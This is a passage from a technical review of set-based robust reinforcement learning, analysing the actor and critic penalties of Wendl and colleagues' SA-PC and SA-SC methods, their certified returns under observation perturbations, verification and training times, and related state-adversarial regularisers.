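where both gradients are with respect to G_A, and the program obtains the second by backpropagation through the critic. For an action with several coordinates, the first logarithm is a sum with one term per coordinate. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between the two sets. At ω = 1 the value set drops out of the actor's update. SA-PC uses this setting and also removes the penalty from the critic's own loss, so it never needs to propagate a set through the critic. From the action set, the gradient passes back to the actor's weights in the same way as in a classifier.

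### What each penalty overlooks

In the example, the actor has one weight, k = 0.5, which determines how strongly it reacts to the state. The policy gradient raises k by 6 times the step size. With η_μ/ε = 1, the published setting, SA-PC's penalty lowers k by 1/k = 2 times the step size. SA-SC with ω = 0 lowers it by 1.5 times the step size, because the action causes three quarters of the width of the value set (0.3 out of 0.4). In this linear case, the gradient with which SA-SC shrinks the action set is always SA-PC's gradient multiplied by the action's share of the width of the value set.

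Changing the critic shows where the two variants go wrong. The table gives the contributions to the change in k:

| Critic | Policy gradient | SA-PC penalty | SA-SC penalty (ω = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q = 6a − s | +6 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Q = 0.2a − s | +0.2 | −2 | −0.18 |
| Q = 0.6a − 0.1s | +0.6 | −2 | −1.5 |

With the second critic, the value hardly depends on the action, so a more robust action gains little. But SA-PC's penalty is as strong as before and now outweighs the policy gradient ten to one. This would do little harm in this state, but the same weights determine the actions in all other states, including those that need a strong reaction. SA-SC avoids this problem because its penalty shrinks along with the action's effect on the value.

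SA-SC relies on the critic estimating that effect accurately, although the critic's own loss favors a flat critic. The third critic is the first scaled down by a factor of ten. Its value set is ten times narrower, but the actions vary just as much and the policy's true return is unchanged. The penalty on the actor stays at 1.5, since a constant factor inside a logarithm has no effect on the gradient, while the policy gradient falls to 0.6. The size penalty now outweighs the policy gradient, so k shrinks. But if the critic becomes flat only in its response to the action, as in the second row, the penalty barely pushes the actor to become robust.

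The squared error limits this flattening, because the critic still has to give different values for recorded transitions with different targets. But the error constrains the critic only at the centres of the boxes around recorded states, so the critic can stay nearly flat inside the boxes and rise steeply between them.

SA-PC allows another shortcut because the actor ends in a hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that keeps every action between −1 and 1. If the input to the tanh varies by 0.5 around 0, the action ranges from −0.46 to 0.46. If it varies by 0.5 around 3, the action ranges only from 0.987 to 0.998. The actor can therefore shrink its action sets by always choosing actions near −1 or 1, without becoming less sensitive in its earlier layers. Only the policy gradient counteracts this, and only where the critic assigns extreme actions a lower value.

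### Why the penalty uses a logarithm

Koller and colleagues penalise the F-radius, while Wendl and colleagues penalise the logarithm of the diameter, which has a different gradient. For the value set with G_Q = [0.3, −0.1], the F-radius has the gradient [0.95, −0.32], which is proportional to G_Q, so a small step shortens both generators by the same percentage. The absolute entries of G_Q sum to 0.4, so the logarithm has the gradient [1/0.4, −1/0.4] = [2.5, −2.5]. A descent step of size 0.02 then changes G_Q to [0.25, −0.05], which shortens the first generator by a sixth and the second by half. The logarithm thus tends to eliminate small generators first.

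The logarithm has the advantage that units do not matter. Halving a diameter lowers the penalty by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 times its weight, whether the action is a torque between −15 and 15 or a signal between −1 and 1. With the F-radius, the coordinate with the larger scale would dominate the penalty.

For several action coordinates, the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the diameters, and this product is the volume of the smallest box around the action set. A box can have a small volume because only one side is short. Diameters of 1 and 0.01 give the same penalty as 0.1 and 0.1, although in the first case a disturbance can still change one action coordinate by a full unit. The gradient does not correct this imbalance, since its component for each coordinate is inversely proportional to that coordinate's diameter. If a set has the single generator (2, 1), the gradient is (0.5,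 1), so the narrower side shrinks faster.

The division by ε also no longer serves its original purpose, which was to make the penalty measure how strongly the network magnifies a disturbance. Inside the logarithm, dividing by ε would only subtract a constant, so no normalisation is necessary. Wendl and colleagues divide outside the logarithm, which makes the penalty stronger as ε gets smaller. With the same η_μ and η_Q, the penalty's coefficient is ten times as large at ε = 0.01 as at ε = 0.1, so anyone who trains at a different radius has to tune η_μ and η_Q again.

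### When the set collapses

The logarithm of the diameter has no lower limit, since it falls towards minus infinity as the diameter approaches 0. A one-weight calculation, which Wendl and colleagues do not make, illustrates the consequences. Let the critic be y = wx with x = 1 ± ε and a target of 2, as in the classifier example. The value set has centre w and diameter 2ε|w|, so apart from a constant the loss for positive w is

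½(w − 2)² + λ ln w, with λ = η_Q/ε

Its slope is w − 2 + λ/w, which is zero where w² − 2w + λ = 0, or w = 1 ± √(1 − λ).

At λ = 0.1, which corresponds to the published critic settings, there is a local minimum at w ≈ 1.95, so the penalty barely moves the weight from 2, less than the F-radius penalty did at τ = 0.1. The other solution, w ≈ 0.05, is a local maximum. Below it, the penalty's pull towards 0, λ/w, is stronger than the target's pull towards 2, and it grows as w shrinks. A weight that starts at 0.04 would therefore fall to 0.

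At λ = 1 the two solutions merge at w = 1 and the loss no longer has a minimum. Its slope is (w − 1)²/w, which is never negative, so the loss keeps falling as w goes to 0. Gradient descent starting above w = 1 would slow down near that point, where the slope is zero, but the random fluctuations of batch training would carry the weight past it. For any λ above 1 the slope is never zero, and w goes straight to 0.

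For a target t, the local minimum exists only if λ is below t²/4, so at λ = 0.1 a target of 0.6 is too small. With the F-radius, a strong penalty can also drive the weight to 0, but the loss remains bounded and the pull toward 0 does not grow as the set shrinks.

A critic with many weights has the same problem. If it gave the same value for every state and action, its squared error would be finite and its penalty would be minus infinity. For any positive η_Q, a useless critic therefore has the lowest possible loss, and training works only while it stays near a better local minimum. The actor's objective also has this problem, because a policy that ignores its observations has an action set of diameter 0.

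This may explain some of the convergence failures Wendl and colleagues observed. With η_Q = 1 (λ = 10 at ε = 0.1), the critic became very flat and training had trouble converging. Very large values of η_μ slowed or prevented convergence to a good policy. They did not check whether the sets in those runs had collapsed towards a point, so learning may have been slow for other reasons.

### The probabilistic derivation

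Wendl and colleagues derive both losses from a probabilistic argument. For the critic, they maximise the probability of a value q given the target y, which Bayes' rule makes proportional to a likelihood times a prior. The likelihood assumes that the target equals q plus normally distributed noise with variance 1/β. The prior assumes that q is equally likely to lie anywhere in the value set, so its density is 1 divided by the diameter. They then replace q with its expected value, for which they take the centre of the set. The negative logarithm of the product is, up to a constant,

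(β/2)(c_Q − y)² + ln(diameter of the value set)

Setting β = ε/η_Q and dividing by β gives the critic's loss.

For the actor, they introduce a variable for whether an action is optimal and assume that its probability is exp(q/α). This is a valid probability only when q is not positive, which suits tasks whose rewards are negative distances from a goal. With uniform priors over the action set and the value set, the logarithm becomes

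c_Q/α − Σ ln(diameters of the action set) − ln(diameter of the value set)

Wendl and colleagues set α = ε/η_μ, which seems to be upside down, in both the preprint and the published version. Multiplying the expression by α, so that the value has weight 1 as in the policy gradient, gives the size terms the weight ε/η_μ, but the definition of the actor's update gives them η_μ/ε. The two would agree if α were η_μ/ε. The mistake does not show in the experiments because η_μ and ε are both 0.1, so either fraction equals 1. With ε = 0.05 and η_μ still 0.1, the definition would give a weight of 2 and the derivation a weight of 0.5. The definition is probably the intended one, since a larger η_μ is supposed to make the policy more robust. The weight ω does not come from the derivation either, which counts both size terms fully.

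The prior is a more basic weakness. A prior normally describes what is plausible before any data arrive, but in this argument the network's own weights determine the interval's width. Training can therefore raise the density without limit by narrowing the interval, whatever the targets are. The collapse in the one-weight example follows directly from this assumption.

Using the centre as the expected value has better support. If the input of a ReLU is spread evenly between l < 0 and u > 0, its average output is u²/(2(u − l)), and Wendl and colleagues prove that the centre of the enclosure equals this average. For an input between −1 and 1, the average is 1/4, which is the off-centre value of the two cancelling neurons.

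The proof holds for one layer at a time and assumes that values are spread evenly over each neuron's interval. That assumption usually fails deeper in the network. For example, if a neuron adds two independent inputs that are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, sums near 0 are more common than sums near 2. The average output of its ReLU is then 1/3, while the centre of the enclosure is 1/2 and the output for the undisturbed input is 0. The preprint states the result for neural networks in general but proves it only for linear and ReLU layers, and the published version restricts it to ReLU networks. Neither version proves it for the tanh at the end of the actor.

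During training, the agent executes the centre of the output set, which is roughly the average action over the box of possible observations and can differ from the network's output for the observed state. DDPG tolerates some difference, since exploration noise already makes the executed actions deviate from the actor's output. However, the target y uses the actor's ordinary output in the next state, so the critic learns about a policy slightly different from the one collecting the data.

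### Memory and computing time

In each network, let n be the number of neurons in the widest layer, N the total number of neurons and κ the number of layers. As in a classifier, the time for a set-based pass is proportional to the number of generators, which here grows with N. For SA-SC, the number of operations per transition is on the order of

n_μ² N_μ κ_μ + n_Q² (N_μ + N_Q) κ_Q

where μ marks the actor and Q the critic. The second term contains N_μ because the action set enters the critic with all the generators it has gathered in the actor. SA-PC needs only the first term plus an ordinary pass through the critic.

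Wendl and colleagues use networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. For a simulated drone that moves only up and down, the state has two numbers and the action has one. The action set can then have 2 + 64 + 32 + 1 = 99 generators, and the value set 2 + 99 + 64 + 32 = 197. Storing the full action set increases the size of a transition in the replay buffer from six numbers to 105, and the buffer holds up to a million transitions. The stored sets also become outdated, because they record how widely an earlier actor's actions varied.

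A set built around a camera image would start with thousands of generators, so *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) builds the set for a robot policy around a compressed representation of the image.

### A smaller set is not a higher worst case

The training loss penalises the size of the output set rather than maximising a lower bound on the return. The abstract of the 2024 preprint claims that the method maximises the worst-case reward, and the stated goal is to maximise the discounted sum of rewards when each reward is the lowest that any observation in the box could cause. This goal is weaker than maximising the worst-case return, because it uses the states the policy ordinarily visits and ignores how a disturbed action changes later states. The algorithm computes neither these lowest rewards nor the worst-case return. The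 abstract of the published version drops the claim and describes the method as penalising the size of the output set.

Maximising the lower end of the value set would be closer to a worst-case objective, although the critic's values are estimates, so their lower end is not a guaranteed bound on the real return. The logarithmic penalty can favour an action with a lower worst value. For example, one action might lead to values between 9 and 11 and another to values between 8.4 and 8.5. With ω = 0 and a weight of 1, the first scores 10 − ln 2 ≈ 9.3 and the second 8.45 − ln 0.1 ≈ 10.8. The second action scores higher because of the penalty, even though its best value is below the worst value of the first.

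Smaller action sets can still raise the worst-case return when a policy overreacts to its observations. A simple controller shows when this happens. Let the state be a distance from a goal at 0, with s′ = s + a, and let the policy be a = −k · (observed state), starting from s = 1 with ε = 0.1. Disturbing every observation in the most harmful direction gives the following distances:

| k | Width of the action set | Undisturbed distance after 3 steps | Largest distance after 3 steps | Largest distance in the long run |
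|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.213 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.388 | 0.3 |

At k = 1.5 the policy overshoots the goal and magnifies the errors in its observations. Reducing k to 1 shrinks the action set by a third and shortens every distance. Reducing k to 0.5 halves the action set, but the agent approaches the goal more slowly, and its largest distance after three steps doubles. In the long run the disturbance can keep it as far from the goal as at k = 1. If the reward is the negative distance, the smallest action set therefore gives a lower return than the middle one, both without disturbance and in the worst case.

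## What set-based agents gained in certified return and lost without disturbance

A small action set limits how far a disturbance can change one decision, but a return depends on every decision in an episode. Wendl and colleagues therefore computed certified returns for whole episodes on four simulated control tasks. They compared two set-based agents, SA-PC and SA-SC, with ordinary DDPG and with agents trained on attacks. SA-PC penalises only the size of the action set, while SA-SC also propagates sets through the critic. The set-based agents had the highest certified returns at large perturbation radii, but SA-PC did worse than the others at small radii.

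### Tasks and baselines

| Task | State | Action | Goal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D quadrotor | Altitude, vertical speed | Thrust | Hover at altitude 0 | 3 s |
| Inverted pendulum | Angle, angular velocity | Torque | Stay upright | 3 s |
| Navigation | Position (2), heading, speed | Turning rate, acceleration | Drive from (3, 3) to (0, 0) around a square obstacle | 8 s |
| 2D quadrotor | Position (2), tilt, and the speed of each | Two thrusts | Hover at the origin | 3 s |

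The reward at each step is the negative of a weighted distance from the goal. For the 1D quadrotor, this distance is the altitude error plus 0.01 times the speed. The Navigation task also subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the vehicle is inside the obstacle.

All actors and critics had two hidden layers with 64 and 32 neurons. Wendl and colleagues trained each method for 2000 episodes with each of five random seeds, using ε = 0.1 for the set-based agents. They then tested the agents at a range of radii. On the Navigation task, ε = 0.1 allows an error of 0.1 in each position coordinate and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in the heading.

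Three of the baselines are versions of DDPG that train on attacked observations. Naive samples several observations from the box and picks the one whose action the critic rates lowest. Grad follows the critic's gradient to a harmful observation, and MAD searches for the observation that changes the action most. The fourth, RORL, is designed mainly for learning from recorded data. It uses an ensemble of critics and smooths the policy using attacks. The 2024 preprint compared the set-based agents only with DDPG, Naive and Grad.

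### From reachable states to a certified return

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, distinguish open-loop verification, which checks a network's outputs for a set of inputs, from closed-loop verification, which checks a network as it controls a system that changes over time. A certified return requires closed-loop verification. Wendl and colleagues used CORA, a MATLAB toolbox that was developed at their university and includes their training algorithm.

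CORA starts from the initial state and widens it by ε in every coordinate to get the set of possible observations. It propagates this set through the actor to enclose the possible actions. It then uses the system's differential equations to enclose all states the system can reach if the agent holds any of these actions until the next time step. These states form the starting set for the next step, and the procedure, called reachability analysis, repeats until the episode ends. If the enclosed states never touch the obstacle, no allowed sequence of disturbances can cause a collision.

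For a reward of the form −wᵀ|s − s\*|, where s\* is the goal and w contains the weights, the certified return adds up the worst reward at each step:

certified return = −Σ γᵗ · max wᵀ|s − s\*|

The maximum runs over all states s in the enclosure for step t. The sum can be too pessimistic even if every enclosure is exact, because the worst states at different steps may belong to different trajectories. For example, suppose a disturbance d between −0.5 and 0.5 moves the state to 1 + d after one step and to 1 − d after two, and the goal is 0. The largest distance from the goal is 1.5 at each step, so the formula without discounting gives a return of −3, although every trajectory has a return of −2.

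By contrast, the formula Wendl and colleagues use for the maximum can give less than the true value. For a zonotope S with centre c, the formula is wᵀ|c − s\*| plus half the diameter of wᵀS, the projection of S onto w. If S is centred on the goal with the single generator (1, −1), and both weights are 1, its end points relative to the goal are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each is at a weighted distance of 2 from the goal, but both project to 0, so the formula gives 0. A safe version would add up the absolute values in each row of G before applying the weights.

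If their program follows the published formula, its results are therefore not strictly certified. On the 1D quadrotor and the pendulum, the speed has a weight of only 0.01, so the error per step is small, at most 0.02 times the half-width of the speed's range. The error could be larger on the other two tasks, where both position coordinates have a weight of 1. The formula also omits the Navigation task's collision penalty, but this doesn't affect the results for agents that provably avoid the obstacle.

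### Certified returns and attacked returns

In the best case, the set-based agents remained verifiable at perturbation radii nine times as large as the other methods allowed. Wendl and colleagues present most of the returns only as curves. On all four tasks, the certified return falls more slowly for set-based agents as the radius grows. On the 1D quadrotor, the benefit extends beyond the training radius of 0.1. At a radius of 0.15, the altitudes and speeds that the SA-PC agent can reach stay within a much smaller range than those of the standard agent, and CORA can prove that the SA-PC agent stabilises the quadrotor.

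The attack-trained agents did better than ordinary DDPG against the attack they were trained on, but their certified returns were no higher than DDPG's. Wendl and colleagues therefore conclude that attack-based training improves robustness only against the attack used in training.

The certified returns alone cannot support that conclusion. Like the TRADES classifiers, an attack-trained policy may resist disturbances well and still have a loose enclosure. The set-based agents lead in certified return partly because their policies are less sensitive and partly because their enclosures are tighter, but how much each contributes is unknown.

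The gap between certified returns and returns under attack appears to be large. In the plots that Wendl and colleagues published in 2024 for the 1D quadrotor, the axis for certified returns extends down to −150, while the axes for returns under the Naive and Grad attacks are labelled only down to −35 and −15. The true worst case of an agent with a low certified return could lie almost anywhere in between. The labels on the two attack axes do not overlap (−35 to −20 and −15 to 5), although both attacks should give the same return at radius 0. The plots therefore show which agent does best under each attack, but are a poor basis for comparing the strength of the attacks.

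For the 1D quadrotor and the pendulum, dynamic programming on a fine grid could estimate the true worst case more closely, because each has only two state variables. It could find a nearly optimal adversary for each trained policy. Comparing the attack-trained and set-based agents' returns under these adversaries would show how much of the difference in certified return comes from conservatism.

### The cost at small radii

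In the preprint, Wendl and colleagues report that SA-PC had a lower certified return at small radii than every other method. In the published version, they confirm that SA-PC can do worse than ordinary DDPG when disturbances are small or zero. On the 1D quadrotor, the SA-PC agent flies at lower vertical speeds and reaches its goal later. It loses reward at every step away from the goal, so the delay lowers its return even when all observations are correct.

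The weight ω, which divides the actor's penalty between the action set (ω = 1) and the value set (ω = 0), changes this trade-off. SA-SC with ω = 0 had about the same certified return as DDPG at small radii, but its return dropped faster than SA-PC's as the radius grew. With ω = 0.5, it behaved much like SA-PC at large radii and still did about as well as DDPG at small ones. This fits how the penalties work, since only the value-set penalty weakens where the action hardly matters.

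The loss in ordinary performance also depends on the learning algorithm. Wendl and colleagues repeated the 1D quadrotor experiment with twin delayed DDPG (TD3), a later version of DDPG that uses two critics to reduce overestimation of values. The results were similar overall, but SA-PC did better at small radii than it had with DDPG. Some of the performance it lost with DDPG may therefore come from how DDPG learns and not from the smaller action sets.

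As expected, raising η_μ, the strength of the actor's penalty, slightly lowered SA-PC's certified return on the 1D quadrotor near a radius of 0 and raised it at larger radii. Wendl and colleagues settled on 0.1, which kept most of the return earned without disturbance.

The effect of the critic's penalty η_Q is less predictable. At η_Q = 1, the setting that flattened the critic, certified returns were low at small radii. Lowering η_Q made the actor more cautious and raised its certified return at large radii. The smaller penalty made the agent more robust because it kept the critic from becoming so flat, and a flat critic barely pushes the actor to become robust. Certified return was highest at every radius with η_Q = 0.01, and reducing η_Q further made the results worse.

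Wendl and colleagues chose η_μ and η_Q by the same certified returns they used to measure success, which somewhat favours the set-based agents. They limited this advantage by using one pair of values for all tasks.

### A loop in which only the bound improves

A small calculation illustrates how a certified return can rise while the policy gets worse, though it does not model how CORA works. It reuses the simple controller that reduces a distance s from 1 towards 0 with the action a = −k(s + v), where v is an observation error between −0.1 and 0.1. The return is now minus the sum of the values of |s| after each of four steps.

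A verifier's bounds can become too loose if it adds the set of states and the set of actions as if any state could occur with any action. For k = 1, the first action lies between −1.1 and −0.9, so the state after one step lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which is correct. The next observation lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does the next action. Adding the two sets gives a state between −0.3 and 0.3. But an agent at 0.1 chooses an action between −0.2 and 0, so it ends up between −0.1 and 0.1 again. The sum includes the case in which an agent at 0.1 moves another 0.2 away from the goal, which this policy never does. In the next two steps, the bound on the distance from the goal grows to 0.7 and then 1.5, while the true maximum stays at 0.1.

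| | k = 1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the first action set | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cost without disturbance | 0 | 0.94 |
| True worst-case cost | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| Bound from independent sets | 2.60 | 1.76 |

Lowering k from 1 to 0.5 improves only the bound, because smaller action sets allow fewer impossible combinations of state and action.

The same loop produces a crossover like the one between DDPG and SA-PC. For an observation error of up to ε, the loose bound on the cost is 26ε for k = 1 and about 0.94 + 8.19ε for the more cautious k = 0.5, so the cautious policy has the better bound once ε exceeds 0.053. The true worst-case costs are 4ε and about 0.94 + 3.06ε, so the cautious policy has the better true worst case only when ε exceeds 1, the agent's initial distance from the goal. Certified returns can therefore cross at a much smaller radius than the true worst cases do.

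A verifier that tracks how the action depends on the state would avoid the problem. For k = 1, it would simplify s + a to −v and find the correct cost of 0.40. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes CORA as representing the network and the dynamics in one framework, so that it can analyze them jointly. CORA should therefore lose much less than the verifier in this example. Some loss remains wherever the network or the dynamics are nonlinear, and smaller action sets reduce that loss too.

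### How long verification takes

Wendl and colleagues also tried to verify a standard agent and a set-based agent on the Navigation task with four toolboxes. The table gives the time in seconds, and a dash means the toolbox could not verify the agent.

| Toolbox | Standard agent | Set-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423.45 | 1.99 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130.12 | 20.65 |
| JuliaReach | – | 4.49 |
| NNV | – | 1903.24 |

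CORA verified the set-based agent more than 200 times as fast as the standard one, and CROWN-Reach verified it about six times as fast. The speedup therefore extends beyond the zonotope methods used in training, though it is largest in CORA, which uses them. NNV still needed almost 32 minutes for the set-based agent.

Two toolboxes proved that the standard agent meets the specification, so in this test it was safe but harder to verify. Elsewhere, Wendl and colleagues show a standard agent hitting the obstacle under small disturbances. The two tests must have used different agents or conditions, because a valid proof rules out any collision.

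The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for closed-loop verification tools that provides the closest thing to an outside check. One of its problems has the same vehicle dynamics and obstacle as the Navigation task, with a standard controller and a robust one. Akinwande and colleagues at Stanford ran the competition's problems in discrete time, replacing the differential equations with fixed steps. CORA needed 265.1 seconds for the standard controller and 7.4 seconds for the robust one, while their own tool, CLIPPER, needed 865.1 and 105.5 seconds.

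These times support the claim that robust training makes verification faster, but not necessarily that set-based training does. Akinwande and colleagues call the robust controller adversarially trained and do not link it to Wendl and colleagues. Both of its hidden layers have 64 neurons, so it isn't the network from Wendl and colleagues' main experiments. The uncertainty also differs, because in the competition problem only the starting position varies, by 0.1 in each direction, and the controller then observes the state correctly. CROWN-Reach, which verified both of Wendl and colleagues' agents, reached no conclusion for either of these controllers.

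### Training time and the Hopper robot

Set-based training also took longer. These are the training times in seconds for ten episodes:

| Task | DDPG | Naive | Grad | MAD | SA-PC | SA-SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D quadrotor | 1.58 | 2.10 | 1.98 | – | 2.77 | 7.92 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1.82 | 2.04 | 2.02 | – | 2.87 | 7.66 |
| Navigation | 2.35 | 2.89 | 2.84 | – | 4.35 | 12.43 |
| Hopper | 44.70 | 58.88 | 69.97 | 134.07 | 343.56 | – |

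On the three small tasks, SA-PC took between 1.6 and 1.9 times as long as DDPG, and SA-SC took four to five times as long. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward, SA-PC took 7.7 times as long as DDPG and 2.6 times as long as MAD. Wendl and colleagues call this a moderate increase, which describes the small tasks better than Hopper. They ran Hopper on different hardware, so its times can be compared only with one another. Part of the increase on Hopper may come from longer episodes, since an episode ends early when the robot falls and a more stable robot completes more steps.

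No existing toolbox can compute reachable sets for Hopper, so there are no certified returns. Instead, Wendl and colleagues recorded the lowest return in 200 episodes with random noise and in 50 episodes under the MAD attack. SA-PC did best in both tests. A stronger attack might change the ranking.

Hopper is also the only task where SA-PC seems to have improved performance without disturbance. Across random starting positions, its lowest noise-free return was consistently higher than that of agents trained against individual attacked observations. A policy that reacts less abruptly may fall less often from an unlucky start, and one early fall is enough to make the minimum very low. This comparison covers only the lowest return, not the average, and SA-PC's noise-free learning curves looked similar to those of ordinary DDPG. A smaller action set therefore need not reduce noise-free performance,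 but the result doesn't show that it generally improves it.

### A robot that watches through a camera

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026), a later paper from another team at the same university, tests set-based training on a camera-guided robot. It separately measures how the training affects the actual variation in the robot's actions and the looseness of the enclosure. The robot learns by imitating demonstrations, so there is no critic or reward. In the main task, it puts a bowl in a drawer and closes the drawer while the camera is rotated by up to 1 degree and shifted by up to 1 millimetre along each axis.

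The team trained the same network in four ways and measured how much a random camera shift changed its actions. For each of 200 starting situations, they drew one camera position and recorded the largest change in any action coordinate except the gripper. The second-largest of these 200 values is the 99% radius. The change in a new situation stays below this radius with at least 99% probability. This guarantee applies to randomly drawn camera positions, not the worst position, and it bounds the change in the action but not the return. To pass the task check, a policy had to succeed in at least 85% of attempts both with and without camera shifts.

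| Training | 99% radius (median of three seeds) | Seeds that passed the task check |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.191 | 3 of 3 |
| Similar actions for clean and shifted images | 0.201 | 3 of 3 |
| PGD attacks | 0.138 | 2 of 3 |
| Set-based | 0.111 | 3 of 3 |

Set-based training had the smallest radius for every seed, so it made the actions less sensitive. Compared with imitation alone, the measured radius fell by a factor of about two, while a bound on the action change calculated from the enclosures fell by a factor of more than 100. Most of the improvement in this bound therefore came from the enclosures overestimating the change less. With set-based training, the enclosure was typically 16 times as wide as the largest change that an attack could find within the same input set. With the other three methods, it was more than 500 times as wide. The certified returns of the quadrotor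 and pendulum agents also combine less sensitive actions with tighter enclosures, though the proportions may differ.

The team also avoided one weakness of the logarithmic penalty by applying their penalty only while the average width of the enclosure exceeds a chosen target, so shrinking the action set all the way to a point brings no further benefit. This may help explain why the team's robots could still do the task, although a check with an 85% threshold can miss smaller losses.

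In a broader comparison on ten tasks with one seed each, the set-trained policy passed the check on three tasks and the ordinary policy on one. On the task both passed, the set-trained policy had a slightly larger radius. The method also depends on the compressed image representation of 32 numbers. When the team penalised the enclosure for the original 1024 image features instead, the enclosure became narrow but the robot failed the task check.

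### What the comparison leaves open

None of Wendl and colleagues' baselines trains a policy on computed bounds, so the results show that training on enclosures leads to higher certified returns than training on attacks, but not that zonotopes or gradient sets are needed for this gain. A simpler penalty on interval bounds might achieve much of it, as it did for MNIST classifiers. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri's method, which trains policies on interval bounds for whole trajectories, would have been a natural comparison.

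The certificates also require a model of the system, although training does not. During training, the sets pass only through the actor and the critic, and the environment supplies ordinary transitions. To calculate the reachable states, however, CORA needs the differential equations and a limit on every disturbance. If a real quadrotor is heavier than its model, the certificate does not cover it. Wendl and colleagues suggest fitting models whose reachable sets contain all measurements of the real system. This makes the assumptions more realistic but cannot guarantee that future measurements will stay within those sets.

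The main limitation is still system size. For the 2D quadrotor, which has six state variables, the preprint's axis for certified returns extends down to −10,000, compared with −150 for the 1D quadrotor. Bounds this low probably mean that the enclosures are very loose for at least some of the agents.

Tests of newer tools suggest that this limit is moving slowly. Of the 12 competition problems that Akinwande and colleagues tried, CLIPPER solved ten and CORA eight. For four problems whose specifications are false, calculating the reachable sets counted as solving. CORA failed on an airplane with 12 state variables and a rotating body with six. Akinwande and colleagues attribute these failures to the amount of computation, which grows with the number of variables and the size of the network. CLIPPER solved both problems but was slower than CORA on the Navigation problems. It encloses the states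 at each step in a box, which fits poorly when the set rotates as the vehicle turns.

None of the six tools in the comparison could verify a quadrotor with 12 state variables over 50 steps. They also failed on a spacecraft docking problem with only four state variables, the same number as the Navigation task. The docking dynamics are linear, but the controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and must keep the spacecraft within a speed limit for 40 steps.

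## Penalising changes in the action: state-adversarial and worst-case-aware training

Current verification tools cannot compute the reachable states of a simulated robot like Hopper. Researchers training robust policies for such robots have therefore mostly limited how far each action can change and tested the result with attacks. Zhang and colleagues established this approach in 2020, in the same paper as their state-adversarial decision process. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) added an estimate of how much each change can reduce the return. Both methods can bound the policy's output over the whole box of possible observations, as set-based training does, but they reduce the bounds to one number per state and take a single gradient from it.

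### A bound on the lost return

Zhang and colleagues start from a theorem about policies that choose actions at random. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s without disturbance, and Ṽ(s) the expected return under the strongest adversary. Then

max [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), with α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R

The maximum on the left is over all states s, and the maximum on the right is over all states s and all observations ŝ in the box around s. R is the largest absolute reward. D is the total variation distance between the two distributions of actions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

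The proof treats the disturbed agent as a second policy, which acts in state s as π would in the state the adversary displays. An older result bounds how much the returns of two policies can differ if their action probabilities are close in every state. In the brackets, the 1 accounts for the different rewards that different actions earn in the same states, and the fraction accounts for the different states those actions lead to.

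The published constant is slightly too small because the derivation omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the first term. Suppose γ = 0.5 and an agent earns 1 per step, but the adversary can give it a 10% chance per step of taking a wrong action, and from that step on it earns −1 forever. Its return falls by 0.73, which exceeds the published bound of 0.6 but not the corrected bound of 0.8. At γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, the correction only raises α from 19,802 · R to 20,000 · R.

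With a constant this large, the theorem's bound is rarely informative for a particular policy. In the three-state environment mentioned earlier, the best undisturbed policy has a return of 100, and the adversary reduces it to 0, but the bound allows a loss of about 20,000. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if D stays below 0.5% in every state. It is loose because it assumes that every changed action reduces the return as much as any action could. The theorem is therefore a reason to penalise changes in the action, but its bound is too loose to serve as a useful certificate.

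### One penalty for three kinds of policy

A PPO policy draws each action from a normal distribution. The network computes the mean μ(s), and the standard deviation σ is the same in every state. Zhang and colleagues replace D with the KL divergence, which limits it from above and has a simple formula for normal distributions. They also replace the maximum over all states with a sum over the states the agent visits. The result is the state-adversarial regulariser:

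½ · Σ_s max_ŝ Σ_i (μ_i(ŝ) − μ_i(s))² / σ_i²

Here i indexes the coordinates of the action. The policy's loss includes the regulariser with weight κ. Summing over visited states loses the theorem's guarantee, because a large change in a rarely visited state hardly affects the sum.

One way to estimate the maximum over ŝ is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a gradient search with added noise. As in TRADES, the gradient is zero at the undisturbed input, so the search needs the noise to move away from it. SGLD finds one observation that changes the action, but this may not be the worst one, so SGLD can underestimate the maximum.

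The other option is convex relaxation, which replaces each activation function with linear upper and lower limits. This gives bounds l and u on the mean action for the whole box. The inner sum is then at most

Σ_i max(u_i − μ_i(s), μ_i(s) − l_i)² / σ_i²

and training reduces this upper limit instead of the unknown maximum. Zhang and colleagues considered IBP alone too loose and unstable. They combined it with a backward pass that carries linear limits from the output to the input, which makes the bounds tighter but takes a few times as long as an ordinary pass through the network.

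For example, let the undisturbed action be 0.5, the bounds 0.3 and 0.6, and σ = 0.2. The lower bound is farther from the action, so the penalty is ½ · (0.2/0.2)² = 0.5. The penalty depends only on the lower bound and the undisturbed action, so the upper bound receives no gradient. A set-based penalty on the width would move both bounds inward. One advantage of the regulariser over the logarithmic penalty of Wendl and colleagues is that it cannot fall below 0 and its gradient weakens as the bounds close in, so a policy gains little from shrinking a small range to a point.

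DDPG gives one action per state, so D equals 1 for any two different actions, however close they are. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagine normally distributed noise added to each action. For small changes, D is then proportional to the distance between the two actions, so the regulariser penalises the largest such distance in the box. Convex relaxation bounds this distance in the same way as for PPO.

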